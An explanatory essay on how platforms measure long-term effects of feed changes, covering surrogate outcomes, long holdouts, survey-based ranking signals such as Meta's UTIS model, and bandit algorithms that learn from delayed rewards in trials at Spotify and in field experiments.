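Like Netflix, most of the workshop's participants had found that effects often shrink or grow after the first few days but rarely change direction. Researchers at Microsoft had reported in 2012 that they couldn't find any experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. Participants also said that an autosurrogate is often hard to beat, at least for getting launch decisions right. It is easier to explain than an index, too, and managers are less likely to trust an index if nobody can tell them why it moved.

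They named three exceptions: changes to the quality or relevance of content, aggressive attempts to make money from players of online games, and some pricing experiments. The table has three cases of the first kind, reported by Cunningham and colleagues and by Sigerson and colleagues. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the fourth case, an advertising trial in which the effect grew without changing sign.

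| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook ranked posts with fewer quality signals | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Activity down after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent down | Time spent up after a year |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
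| Pandora raised the number of ads by 1% | Listening down about 0.02% | Listening down 0.07% after 21 months |

In the first case, most of the impact came from switching off the signals that demoted clickbait and pages full of adverts. People probably click on such posts for a while before they learn that the feed wastes their time. Something similar happened in an experiment where Microsoft's search engine, Bing, deliberately made its results less relevant. People put more effort into refining their searches, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often. A company that took more searching as a good sign would have misread the early data.

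Goli and colleagues' trial at Pandora covered almost 35 million listeners from 2014 to 2016. Nine groups heard different numbers of ads, and by the last month the group with the most ads was listening about 3% less than the control group, while the group with the fewest was listening about 2% more. The effects kept growing for 12 to 15 months before they settled. A trial of a month or two would have shown the direction of the effects correctly but could have underestimated the loss of listeners by a factor of three, which could easily make extra ads look profitable when they weren't.

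A company that had run one such trial could multiply the early results of its next one by three, but only for the same outcome. In a later Pandora experiment with over seven million users, *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* found that effects on listening took more than a year to stabilize, as before, while effects on paid subscriptions took less than six months.

### What long holdouts can measure

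YouTube measured its recovery against a *holdout*, a randomly chosen group of users kept on the old system. Facebook's two-year test instead gave a random group a ranking formula with fewer quality signals. Holdouts require engineers to maintain two systems and leave some users without improvements. Teams also often keep adding features for everyone outside the holdout, so the final difference measures their combined effect, and nobody can tell which feature caused it. Even without new features, an algorithm that keeps learning from new data will change over a year.

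Workshop participants nevertheless concluded that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment. A few long experiments are enough to show that a proxy fails, but to build a proxy from experiments, the company needs at least as many long ones as there are measures in the index.

### How far to trust the industry's experience

Sigerson and colleagues' report that reversals are rare comes mainly from people who work for platforms, and outsiders can't check most of the experiments behind it. The participants suspected, plausibly, that published work exaggerates reversals because they make better stories, but they also acknowledged that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time. The famous reversals are poorly documented too. Cunningham and colleagues take the YouTube figures from a quotation in a book, and don't say how large Facebook's decline was after two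 years.

A more serious problem is that companies don't choose long experiments at random. According to Sigerson and colleagues, teams usually end ordinary tests with very large effects, good or bad, and are especially quick to end those that look harmful. If a company drops every change that reduces watch time in the first two weeks, it will never find out which of them would have raised it after three months. That rule would have excluded YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos. The lack of reversals from bad to good is therefore partly a result of which experiments companies continue.

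Microsoft also counted a reversal only when both the early and the late result were statistically significant. A change that clearly helped at first and then did slight harm wouldn't count unless the experiment was large enough to detect the harm.

The low rate of reversals is also an average over experiments that mostly test small adjustments. A feed meant to improve well-being would probably show less sensational content and send fewer notifications, and those are the kinds of change for which early results have pointed in the wrong direction. For such a feed, Facebook's and YouTube's experience seems a better guide than the Netflix average.

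### Outcomes that leave no trace in the logs

Nearly all of this evidence concerns how much people use a service or how much money it makes. Such outcomes have an obvious autosurrogate, meaning an early measurement of the same outcome. For example, a company can use the first two weeks of viewing to predict two months of it. Logs contain no early measurement of well-being or polarization. The closest equivalent is an early wave of the questionnaire that measures them, which costs as much per answer as a later wave.

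The effects are also very small. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 SD after one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare a major ranking change with a six-month holdout, and found no difference in general well-being. If the two groups were equal in size, the survey had a good chance of detecting an effect of about 0.02 SD. If a proxy rises in such a test and well-being doesn't, that is some evidence against the proxy, but it doesn't show which proxy would be better.

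Suppose the true effects of a company's past changes on well-being had a spread of 0.03 SD, which is generous given those results, and a correlation of 0.5 with the changes' effects on some proxy. Suppose also that the logs measure the proxy effects almost perfectly and that each trial surveys 2,000 people per arm. The company would need about 60 trials and 240,000 questionnaires to have an 80% chance of showing that the effects on the proxy and on well-being are related. At $10 per questionnaire, testing one proxy would cost $2.4 million, which few companies other than large platforms could afford.

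Surveys make correlated noise easier to avoid. Logs cover everyone, so the company can measure the proxy on users who never received the questionnaire. This splits the experiment into separate samples for the proxy and the survey at almost no cost.

Narrower outcomes would also make validation cheaper. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that it could reduce teenagers' unwanted contact from strangers, but that raising general well-being was quite difficult. Instagram found that hiding "like" counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% without affecting general well-being. A proxy for unwanted contact is therefore easier to test than a proxy for life satisfaction, though the company would have to decide whether the narrower outcome is what it cares about.

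Companies could also survey existing holdouts. Facebook has kept a random group of users free of ads in their feeds for nine years. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) measured how much 53,083 users benefited from Facebook, using an experiment that involved deactivating accounts and gave people a reason to answer truthfully. They found no significant difference between users with and without ads. Four of the seven researchers worked at Meta, and the study tested ads rather than a proxy, but it shows that a company can still measure, years after an experiment began, an outcome that its logs don't record.

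Such a survey has to reach people who have stopped using the service. At Pandora, people who had quit by the final month of the experiment accounted for about 40% of the listening lost to extra ads.

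## How do platforms turn survey answers into a ranking signal?

Outcome surveys are too slow and expensive to guide everyday ranking, so platforms that want to know what users think mostly ask about single posts or videos. Even then they get few answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou shows a satisfaction question on about 0.5% of video views and that users respond less than 2% of the time, which is less than one answer for every 10,000 views.

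A platform therefore uses the answers it has to predict the ones it doesn't. The process usually has five steps:

1. Choose viewing sessions at random.
2. Ask the user one question about a video they have just seen.
3. Give extra weight to answers from the kinds of people who rarely respond.
4. Train a model to predict how any user would answer about any video.
5. Add the prediction to the score that ranks the feed.

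Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop with seven platforms, five of which were already using item surveys. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) applies the prediction step to the AI-written overviews in search results.

### From watch time to surveys

In 2011 Cristos Goodrow, an engineer at YouTube, urged his colleagues to maximize watch time instead of views. He argued that people were happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute video. According to *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020), YouTube moved away from this idea because it found that longer viewing didn't always mean a better experience. In 2015 it began surveying users about whether they were satisfied with particular recommendations.

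Facebook made a similar change in January 2018. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told product teams to aim for "meaningful social interactions" instead of relevant content, and cited research linking strong relationships to well-being. The company asked a panel of thousands of people which content they had found most meaningful and built a model to predict which posts would lead to meaningful interactions.

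Facebook assumed that its model would find posts that started worthwhile conversations, and that more of those conversations would make people better off. It tested this change in its 2018 survey of 100,000 people, mentioned in the previous section, and found no difference in general well-being. Cunningham and colleagues also report a 2018 holdout test in which the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating rose by 0.5%, so the change may have slightly improved people's opinion of Facebook.

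### Choosing the question

Small differences in wording can change the answers a lot. Several workshop participants found that people respond differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry. Users also rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale, and "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube once dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

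A company can also choose a survey question because of the answers it produces. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can search for an innocuously worded question to justify a more controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation.

Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of it, so the survey misses people who skip a video at once. Li and colleagues defend the question by showing that satisfied users also behave more positively, for example by watching for longer. This suggests that people understand the question, but it can't show that their answers add anything to the behavioural data the platform already had.

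### Correcting for who answers

*Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) studied a large recommender system at Google. Users answered about 2% of its surveys, and they were more likely to answer about items they liked. A model trained on the raw answers would therefore overestimate how satisfied users were overall.

The usual correction is *inverse-probability weighting*. If people of a certain kind have a probability *p* of answering, each of their answers counts 1/*p* times. Suppose a platform shows 10,000 surveys to regular users and 10,000 to occasional users:

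| | Regular users | Occasional users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 4% | 1% | 2.5% |
| Answers | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| "Satisfied" answers | 320 | 50 | 370 |
| Weight of each answer | 25 | 100 | |
| Answers after weighting | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| "Satisfied" after weighting | 8,000 | 5,000 | 13,000 |

The raw answers suggest that 74% of users are satisfied (370 of 500). The weighted figure is 65%, because weighting makes the occasional users count as much as the regular ones. In training, the platform multiplies the model's error on each answer by that answer's weight, so mistakes about people who rarely respond matter more.

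Google's researchers trained one model to predict both satisfaction and the chance that a person would answer the survey. It could learn the second task from all the surveys that people ignored. The researchers capped the weights because large ones make the results erratic, with a few answers standing in for thousands of people. In the example, a cap of 50 would make the estimate less noisy but bring it only to 70%, part of the way to 65%. When they used the corrected model to rank items for real users, unsatisfying engagement fell overall. It fell most among people who seldom answered surveys and rose slightly among those who answered most often.

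Weighting works only if the people in each group who answer resemble those who don't. Suppose satisfied occasional users are three times as likely to respond as dissatisfied ones. If half of the occasional users' answers are still "satisfied", only 25% of occasional users are actually satisfied. The true average across both groups would then be 52.5%, but the weighted estimate would still be 65%, and no one could detect the error from the data. Randomly choosing who sees a survey doesn't solve this, because answering is still optional, as *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out for A/B tests.

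Corrected survey models have still brought improvements. According to *USM* (2024), launching one reduced reports of content by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and survey answers calling content inappropriate by 2.06%.

### Meta's interest model

In January 2026 Meta described the User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model, a system for Reels, Facebook's short-video feed. Every day Meta asks a random sample of users, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and Meta converts the answers to yes or no to reduce noise. It also weights them to correct for who was asked and who responded.

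Meta collects thousands of answers a day, far too few to train a large ranking model from scratch. But its main model already predicts how each user will behave, such as whether they will like or share a video. UTIS is a small additional layer that takes those predictions, along with some other information about the user and the video, and learns which combinations go with a "yes". Meta tested it against its previous rule for guessing people's interests:

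| Measure | Previous rule | UTIS |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of all guesses that were right) | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision (share of predicted matches that were real) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall (share of real matches it found) | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures imply that about 39% of the videos in the test were real matches. Always guessing "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the previous rule. That guess would be useless for choosing videos, so precision and recall are more informative than accuracy. Both improved considerably, although more than a third of the matches UTIS predicts are still wrong.

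Meta adds the UTIS prediction to its final ranking formula, where it modestly boosts likely matches and moves unlikely ones down. Meta also uses the predictions earlier, to choose which videos to consider. In A/B tests with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose 5.4%, low ratings fell 6.84%, violations of content rules fell 0.34%, and total engagement rose 5.2%.

Meta is reporting on its own product, and its post doesn't give the length of the tests, margins of error or a definition of total engagement. The engagement figure is surprisingly large, given that YouTube's engineers in 2016 were looking for changes that raised watch time by as little as 0.2%, according to Stray. The better ratings are easier to believe, but Meta trained UTIS to predict the kind of survey answer it later used to judge the results. The ratings show that the system found videos people said they were interested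 in, but not that it made people better off.

Kuaishou trains its main ranking model directly on survey answers. It gives the survey signal its own small set of parameters so that the much larger volume of clicks doesn't overwhelm it. It also adjusts the main model to rank videos that satisfied people above those that didn't. Li and colleagues tested this for seven days in two parts of the app. Satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%, and watch time rose by about half a percent in both.

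Even a poor prediction of individual answers can improve a feed. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, so they explained only 4% of the variation. But a feed can pick the videos with the highest predictions. If the predictions follow a bell curve, the top tenth of videos would get answers about 0.35 standard deviations above the average. Several platforms at the workshop noted that the same model can perform differently on different kinds of content, such as cats and politics, so an average correlation may hide the kinds it predicts worst.

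### Asking people whether they will come back

In *Retentive Relevance*, another team at Meta (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) asked users how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". They compared 63,708 answers with other users' answers to the interest question and to "Was this video worth your time?"

They first tried to predict who would come back the next day. A model using people's past behaviour and other data was right 78% of the time, and adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%. The other two questions made no significant difference. This doesn't contradict Meta's claim that UTIS improved retention. As with surrogates in medicine, a measure can fail to predict who will return but still help a platform choose what to show people so that more of them do, or the reverse.

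Bakhshi and colleagues then trained a model to predict answers for every user and video. They counted "likely" and "very likely" as positive and dropped neutral answers, which had made the model less accurate. If *p* is the predicted chance of a positive answer, the ranking score changes as follows:

- If *p* is above 0.76, the video gains a fixed bonus, α.
- If *p* is below 0.38, the video loses β(0.38 − *p*), so the penalty grows as *p* falls.
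- Anywhere in between, the score stays the same.

The team tunes α and β, which set the size of the changes. It chose the thresholds so that 80% of boosted videos would deserve the boost, but only 60% of demoted videos would deserve the demotion. The graded penalty limits the damage from mistaken demotions, because a video just below the threshold loses very little.

Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large as the effect. Like rates rose by 0.17%, while reports of content fell by 1.4% and "not interested" clicks fell by 2.6%. The study reports these changes as percentages in one place and percentage points in another, but only percentages make sense for a count of sessions. The survey signal seems to have done more to remove videos people disliked than to bring people back.

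The study presents its measure as one of long-term value, but it compared the answers with behaviour one day later and tested the new ranking for two weeks. The question also asks how likely users are to return, which isn't the same as whether they benefit. Someone who opens the app every night but wishes she didn't could truthfully answer "very likely".

### Survey predictions as a reward

Google has used predicted survey answers as part of a system's reward. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2022) examined more than two million items that users had rated. People gave quite different ratings to items they had finished to the same extent, so the ratings contained information that viewing alone did not.

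The researchers multiplied the engagement reward for each item by the predicted probability that the user would call it satisfying. If that probability was below 75%, they set the reward to zero. Suppose the engagement reward is minutes watched. A ten-minute view with a 90% chance of satisfaction earns 9 points, and a twelve-minute view with a 70% chance earns nothing. Without the cut-off, the second view would earn 8.4. In live tests, multiplication alone reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement, while the version with the cut-off did both.

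They trained the satisfaction model and the recommender together, but added the predictions to the reward only after the satisfaction model had learned enough to be useful. In a test lasting over a month, five-star answers rose by 0.48%, and one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89%. Because real answers were scarce, the main measure of success was based on a separate model's predictions. On that measure, satisfying engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%. The second model had a different design, but if both learned from the same unrepresentative respondents, they could make the same errors. The changes in real answers, along with a 1.11% fall in dislikes, make it less likely that the improvement was an artefact of the models.

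### When people dislike what they click on

Surveys are most useful where people's opinions conflict with their behaviour. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based feed with a chronological one in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. The engagement-based feed showed more posts that were emotionally charged and hostile to other groups, and users said these posts made them feel worse about their political opponents. Cunningham and colleagues report that in a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, ranking political posts partly by predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey question reduced views of misinformation by 12%.

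Using such predictions can also reduce how often people visit. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes experiments in which Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. Widely seen posts were more likely to be rated "bad". Facebook trained a model to predict these answers and demoted the posts it flagged. Users then saw fewer objectionable posts but opened Facebook less often. According to an internal summary, the results were good except for the drop in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach".

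The team then demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. More objectionable content stayed in people's feeds, visits did not fall, and Facebook approved this version. A spokesman said the company never changed its feed solely because of the effect on time spent. Still, both versions used the same kind of prediction, and how much it improved the feed depended on how much weight the company was willing to give it. An early drop in visits was also weak evidence of a lasting loss, since YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos had reduced watch time only at first.

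Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms had at least one survey model whose predictions correlated with long-term retention, though they knew of no clear public evidence of this. If the link is causal, a platform that uses those predictions to rank content may keep more users without sacrificing growth. It would still have little commercial reason to act on survey answers when doing so would reduce retention.

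### What answers about single videos leave out

Suppose one feed shows a user 40 videos an evening, with an average rating of 4.0, and another shows her 60, with an average of 4.2. The second feed scores higher on item surveys. If she sleeps half an hour less because of the extra 20 videos, her answers won't reflect it, because she was never asked about the evening as a whole. She also isn't comparing each video with what she would have done without the app, and estimating the feed's effect on her life would require that comparison.

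Some harms depend on how many similar videos a person sees. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which may be fine for most people but could seriously affect someone with an eating disorder whose feed is full of them. That person might well say that each video matches her interests, and a system trained on her answers would then show her more.

More accurate predictions wouldn't solve this, because even a perfect model would predict only opinions of single videos. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their measure misses the wider context of a session, and suggest asking about whole sessions instead. Those answers would cover more of the experience, but they still wouldn't show the effects of months of use. Measuring those effects would take a trial with an outcome survey, such as the one Stray and colleagues ran on polarization. The published tests of these newer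 systems at Meta, Google and Kuaishou report no such outcome.

### Proposals for ranking by long-term value

The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, argues in *Better Feeds* (2025) that platforms should find out what people value over the long term and optimize for it, which requires data other than engagement. It also wants platforms to explain how their feeds work, give users real choices with protective defaults, and publish audited assessments of long-term effects.

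Its companion paper, *Long-Term User Value* (2025), defines the goal as users' "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". It treats the controls and settings people choose for themselves as the best evidence. If a platform lacks these, it can look at which accounts people follow or survey them. Predictions from survey answers, such as those UTIS makes, are a reasonable alternative when direct answers aren't available. The institute also suggests outside surveys that ask whether users regret their time on a platform or feel they have lost control. These surveys could reveal that a supposedly long-term measure isn't working.

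On most platforms, at most a few percent of people use the controls, which is a practical weakness of relying on them. They may also reveal less about people's wishes than the institute assumes. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document reporting that only 0.72% of people chose to hide "like" counts, but 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. At least some of these settings reflected the default more than a considered preference. Making controls easier to find can increase their use, by as much as ten times on one platform.

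A more basic objection is that people who keep returning to a platform for months presumably get something of value from it. This argument came up in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), an interview with Jonathan Stray and Ravi Iyer, who study alternatives to engagement. Long-term retention is probably better evidence of value than clicks. But people also return out of habit or because their friends are there, and regret surveys could help distinguish those cases from satisfaction.

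The institute's follow-up, *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, describes the use of surveys to choose content as "far from pervasive", because answers are noisy and frequent questions annoy people. Cunningham's workshop, which mostly involved large platforms, gave a more optimistic picture. Other obstacles are that small platforms may struggle to spare enough users for a year-long holdout, and that many companies judge employees by how much engagement they produce.

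The definition of long-term value is also broad. Meta's question about returning to the platform is forward-looking, and the answers are explicit statements from users, so a company could argue that it meets the definition while rewarding videos that keep people coming back. That would be harder to argue if the company asked about consequences, as the dating app Hinge does when it asks users whether they met a match in person and how the date went. Most feeds have no single event like a date to ask about, so they would have to ask about the combined effects of many small recommendations.

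## How can a system learn while its reward is still weeks away?

A system that learns directly from a slow outcome, rather than from item surveys, has to keep making choices before the results of its earlier ones arrive.

### Choosing while learning

Suppose a company has five versions of a chatbot. It gives each new user one of them and asks the next day whether the conversation helped. One version would get a yes from 60% of users and each of the other four would get a yes from 50%, but the company doesn't know this in advance. It also never finds out what a user would have said about the other versions. Researchers call this kind of problem a *bandit*, after an old nickname for slot machines.

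*Regret* is the total reward the company loses by not using the best version for everyone from the start. If it splits users evenly, four fifths of them get a version that is 10 percentage points worse, so the company helps 80 fewer people per 1,000 users. Switching everyone to whichever version leads after the first few users could be even worse, because a weaker version might be ahead by luck and the company would never collect the data to correct the mistake. It therefore needs some *exploration*, which means trying versions that don't currently look best.

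*Thompson sampling*, which dates from 1933, explores a version more when there is more doubt about it. The system keeps a probability distribution over each version's possible success rates. When a user arrives, it draws one rate at random from each distribution, uses the version with the highest draw, and later updates that version's distribution with the user's answer. The chance that a user gets a version therefore equals the current probability that it is the best.

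Suppose 100 people have tried each version, and 60 said yes to the best one and 50 to each of the others. If the system began by treating all success rates as equally likely, it will now send about 79% of users to the best version and about 5% to each of the others. The expected regret drops from 80 to about 21 per 1,000 users and tends to keep falling as evidence builds.

### What delay costs

Suppose the company asks its question after 90 days instead, and ten new users join each day. The first 900 users get their versions before any answers arrive, so about 72 fewer of them get a version that helps. From then on, the system always lacks answers from the latest 900 users.

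If the success rates never change, the delay sets the company back only once, and then the company catches up. Vernade, György and Mann (2020), in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, explain that a delay then adds regret proportional to its length. Learning is harder when the success rates change, because each change makes the answers that haven't arrived yet out of date. If the best version changes every 90 days, every answer is obsolete when it arrives and the company can't learn anything.

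Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, consider the general case in which rewards may change in any way over time. Let *K* be the number of options, *T* the number of rounds (a round is one choice) and *d* the delay in rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the lowest regret that any method can guarantee grows as

√((*K* + *d*)*T*).

A delay of 90 rounds therefore adds about as much regret as having 90 more versions to choose from. Dividing by *T* gives the average regret per round, √(*K*/*T* + *d*/*T*). A company with more users fits more rounds into each day, which shrinks *K*/*T*. But *d* and *T* grow together, so *d*/*T*, the delay as a share of the whole project, stays the same. With a three-month wait in a one-year project, it is 1/4 however many users the company has.

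### When early signals help

Soon after the system chooses an option, users often do something that hints at their final answer. In Esposito and colleagues' model, the system immediately sees one of *S* possible signals, such as whether a person comes back daily, weekly or not at all, and receives the final reward *d* rounds later. The reward depends on the signal but not on which option produced it, which is the surrogacy assumption again.

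Vernade and colleagues give the example of a book recommendation service that can tell at once whether a user downloads a book but learns only later whether the user reads it. If people who download a book remain equally likely to read it, even as its popularity changes from week to week, the service can pool all its past results to estimate how often a download leads to reading. It can then value each new download without waiting.

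If the link between signal and reward is stable in this way, the regret grows as

√((*K* + min(*S*, *d*))*T*),

where min(*S*, *d*) is the smaller of the two numbers. If the link can change arbitrarily, the rate goes back to √((*K* + *d*)*T*), so the signals guarantee no improvement. The link between options and signals, by contrast, may change freely in both cases.

If a programme enrols one person a day for 1,000 days, offers ten versions and surveys each person after 90 days, the formula gives √(100 × 1,000), or about 316, without early signals. With five signals and a stable link, it gives √(15 × 1,000), or about 122. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms, so these numbers show how regret scales but don't predict the actual loss.

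The figure of 122 also leaves out a start-up loss, because the system has to see some final rewards for each signal before it can use the signal in their place. Esposito and colleagues show that this loss can be of order (*d* + 1)√*S*, which is about 203 here and larger than the 122. Their algorithm may have to wait for the real reward in up to 2*Sd* rounds, or 900 of the 1,000. The start-up loss doesn't grow with *T*, so signals help more in a longer programme. Over 10,000 rounds, the two formulas give 1,000 and 387, and the start-up loss is still about 203.

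Splitting the signals too finely can hurt performance. In a simulation with 14 signals and a delay of only four rounds, the algorithm that used the signals did worse than one that did not use them.

The link between an early signal and well-being may not stay stable. Daily use of a new feed might correlate with satisfaction in the first few months but with habit a year later. A company would have to keep surveying people to detect the change, and each survey's results would be three months old when they arrived.

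### Spotify's impatient bandit

Spotify recommends podcasts partly by predicting how many days a listener will play a show in the 60 days after discovering it. Its earlier system learned only from people who had discovered the show at least 60 days before, so it gave every newer show the same default value. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) built a replacement that learns from incomplete 60-day records.

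In its simplest form, the model describes each show by 60 numbers, the shares of its new listeners who play it on each of the 60 days after discovery. Data from older shows provide a *prior*, or starting belief about a new show. The prior includes the typical value of each number, how much it varies between shows, and how the numbers are correlated. For example, shows with a high share on day 3 might also tend to have a high share on day 50. When the first three days of data come in, the model updates its estimates for all 60 days, and its estimate of the total becomes more certain.

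How much early data help depends on their correlation ρ, across shows, with the eventual result. If many people have tried a show, early data reduce the standard deviation of the uncertainty about its result to √(1 − ρ²) of its original value, or 44% when ρ is 0.9. The upper limit that Zhang and colleagues prove for their algorithm's regret shrinks in the same proportion.

They first ran simulations with real listening data from 200 podcasts. The algorithm did only slightly worse than a hypothetical one that received all 60 days of data immediately. A version that used only whether people returned on the second day kept choosing the wrong shows, however long it ran. When the researchers replaced the prior with one that contained no information from old shows, the algorithm did about as badly as one that waited 60 days for every result.

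Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test on a shelf of recommended podcasts on its home page. For recently released shows, the new system raised 60-day listening per appearance on someone's screen by over 50%. The share of appearances that led someone to try a show rose by nearly 30%, so people who tried one also listened at least 15% longer on average. Across all shows, listening per appearance rose by over 10%, although slightly fewer people tried something new.

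These are very large effects for an A/B test, but the gain for new shows is measured against a system that had no information about how long their listeners stayed. The tested version also ranked shows by its best estimates and didn't deliberately explore uncertain ones. The test therefore provides strong evidence for learning from partial results but little evidence about Thompson sampling.

### What is lost when few people answer

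Spotify's reward is the listening it logs for every user over 60 days, so by day 10 it already has part of the total. A survey gives no such partial result before it is answered. To learn anything by day 10, a company that relies on a survey would need to send an earlier one or use behaviour as a signal, perhaps through a surrogate index.

A company with few survey answers would also struggle to learn a good prior. Suppose it has tried many versions of its feed, and their true effects on well-being have a spread of 0.03 SD. If each version had 5,800 survey answers, matching the median podcast's 5,800 listeners in Zhang and colleagues' data, about 84% of the variation in the versions' average scores would reflect real differences. That share would fall to about 8% with 100 answers per version, so a prior built on those averages would mostly reflect chance.

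Spotify can also trace sixty days of listening to a podcast back to the moment someone discovered it. But a well-being score can't be attributed to any single video, so a bandit learning from such scores would have to choose between whole versions of a feed and keep each person on one version for months.

### Choosing messages and charities from survey answers

Some researchers have run bandits whose reward was an answer or a choice within a survey. Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2023), in *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria*, recruited 15,292 people to talk to a chatbot on Facebook Messenger. They wanted to discourage people from sharing false claims about COVID-19 without discouraging them from sharing true ones. Participants saw two true and two false posts and said whether they would share each one, publicly or privately. They then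 received a treatment and did the same with four new posts. The scoring subtracted one point for each intention to share a false post and added half a point for each intention to share a true one.

In the learning stage, 4,761 people received one of 40 combinations of messages and labels on posts. A form of Thompson sampling gave more people the combinations that had worked for similar participants. The average score was −0.445, a gain of 0.011 (p = 0.74) over the estimated −0.456 if the researchers had used all the combinations equally often. Offer-Westort and colleagues suggest that the algorithm may have favored combinations early on that only seemed to work.

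The learning stage was also too small to measure the benefit of adapting. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.054 to 0.076. When the researchers later tested the best single message, it raised the score by only 0.066, so adapting could have caused a slight loss or a gain as large as that message's effect.

Adapting was more useful for narrowing down the treatments. Offer-Westort and colleagues tested the most promising ones in a second stage with 10,531 new people. A message that prompted people to think about accuracy reduced intentions to share false posts by 2.3 percentage points, from about 47%. Fact-check labels and links to related articles had no detectable effect. A policy that chose among four messages based on a person's characteristics did no better than sending everyone the accuracy message. A policy that chose between only two messages did better, with a 3.3-point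 reduction, but the researchers hadn't planned that analysis in advance.

Molitor (2026), in *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification*, reanalysed the data to find out how early the researchers could have ruled out each message. Checking results repeatedly normally raises the risk of a false alarm, so he used confidence intervals wide enough to remain valid however often someone looks. His method drops a message once the top of its interval falls below the bottom of another's. It ruled out the two worst of eight options, including a control, after about 1,000 people, and the control after about 13,000. Three messages remained at the end.

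So a survey bandit can discard poor options fairly early even when it can't find the best one. The number of people needed to find the best option is roughly proportional to one over the square of its lead over the second best, just as in an ordinary trial. The reward in this experiment also came within the same chat, an advantage that a well-being trial wouldn't have.

In *Contextual Bandits in a Survey Experiment on Charitable Giving*, Athey, Byambadalai and colleagues (2022) tried to learn which charity to show to which kind of person. They showed each participant one of eight charities and asked them to rate, from −10 to 10, how people like them would feel if the researchers gave it $1,000. They compared ways of collecting the data in simulations based on real answers, because running the experiment many times would have cost too much.

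In simulations based on a pilot, standard Thompson sampling gave participants better-matched charities during the experiment, with about 25% less regret than uniform assignment, which uses every charity equally often. But the policy learned from its data afterwards was about 0.5% worse than the one learned from uniform assignment. Two variants designed to learn better policies also did slightly worse than uniform assignment. This is probably because these methods drop charities before there is enough data on the minority of people who would like them.

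Athey and colleagues therefore set a minimum probability of assigning each charity, which falls slowly as data come in. With their settings, each charity would still be assigned to at least 8% of people after 1,500 participants. They also learned the final policy from only the four most promising charities. Their method produced policies about 1% better than uniform assignment, with about 20% less regret. The gap between uniform assignment and Thompson sampling is less certain. In later simulations using data from the main experiment, it was mostly within the margin of error, and Thompson sampling did better where people's preferences differed least.

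The main experiment showed that matching people to charities could help a lot. The learned policy scored 5.7, compared with 4.7 for showing everyone Greenpeace, the best single choice. But the researchers had picked charities that divide people, including the National Rifle Association and Planned Parenthood. Versions of a feed are unlikely to differ so much in their effects on well-being.

### Jobseekers in Jordan

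In *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment*, Caria, Gordon and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to help Syrian refugees and Jordanians find work: a cash grant of about $92, information about interviews and workers' rights, and help with planning a job search. A control group got only a small payment and a basic leaflet. The 3,770 participants joined between February and November 2019, and the reward was whether they said in a phone survey six weeks later that they had a paid job.

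The researchers used a "tempered" version of Thompson sampling. It picked one of the four options at random 20% of the time. Otherwise it used Thompson sampling, with separate but linked estimates for 16 groups defined by nationality, sex, education and work experience. Every option therefore had at least a 5% chance of being chosen. Raising this minimum makes the estimated effects more precise but gives more people an option that probably isn't the best for them.

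In the working paper of the same name, Quinn, Caria and colleagues (2020) report that none of the three treatments had a meaningful effect on employment after six weeks, though they estimate that giving each group its best option raised employment by about 1 percentage point, or 20%. After four months, the cash grant had raised employment among the refugees by 3.8 points, or 70%, and their earnings by 65%, while the effects of the other two treatments had faded. The algorithm learned from a survey taken too early to show the largest benefit.

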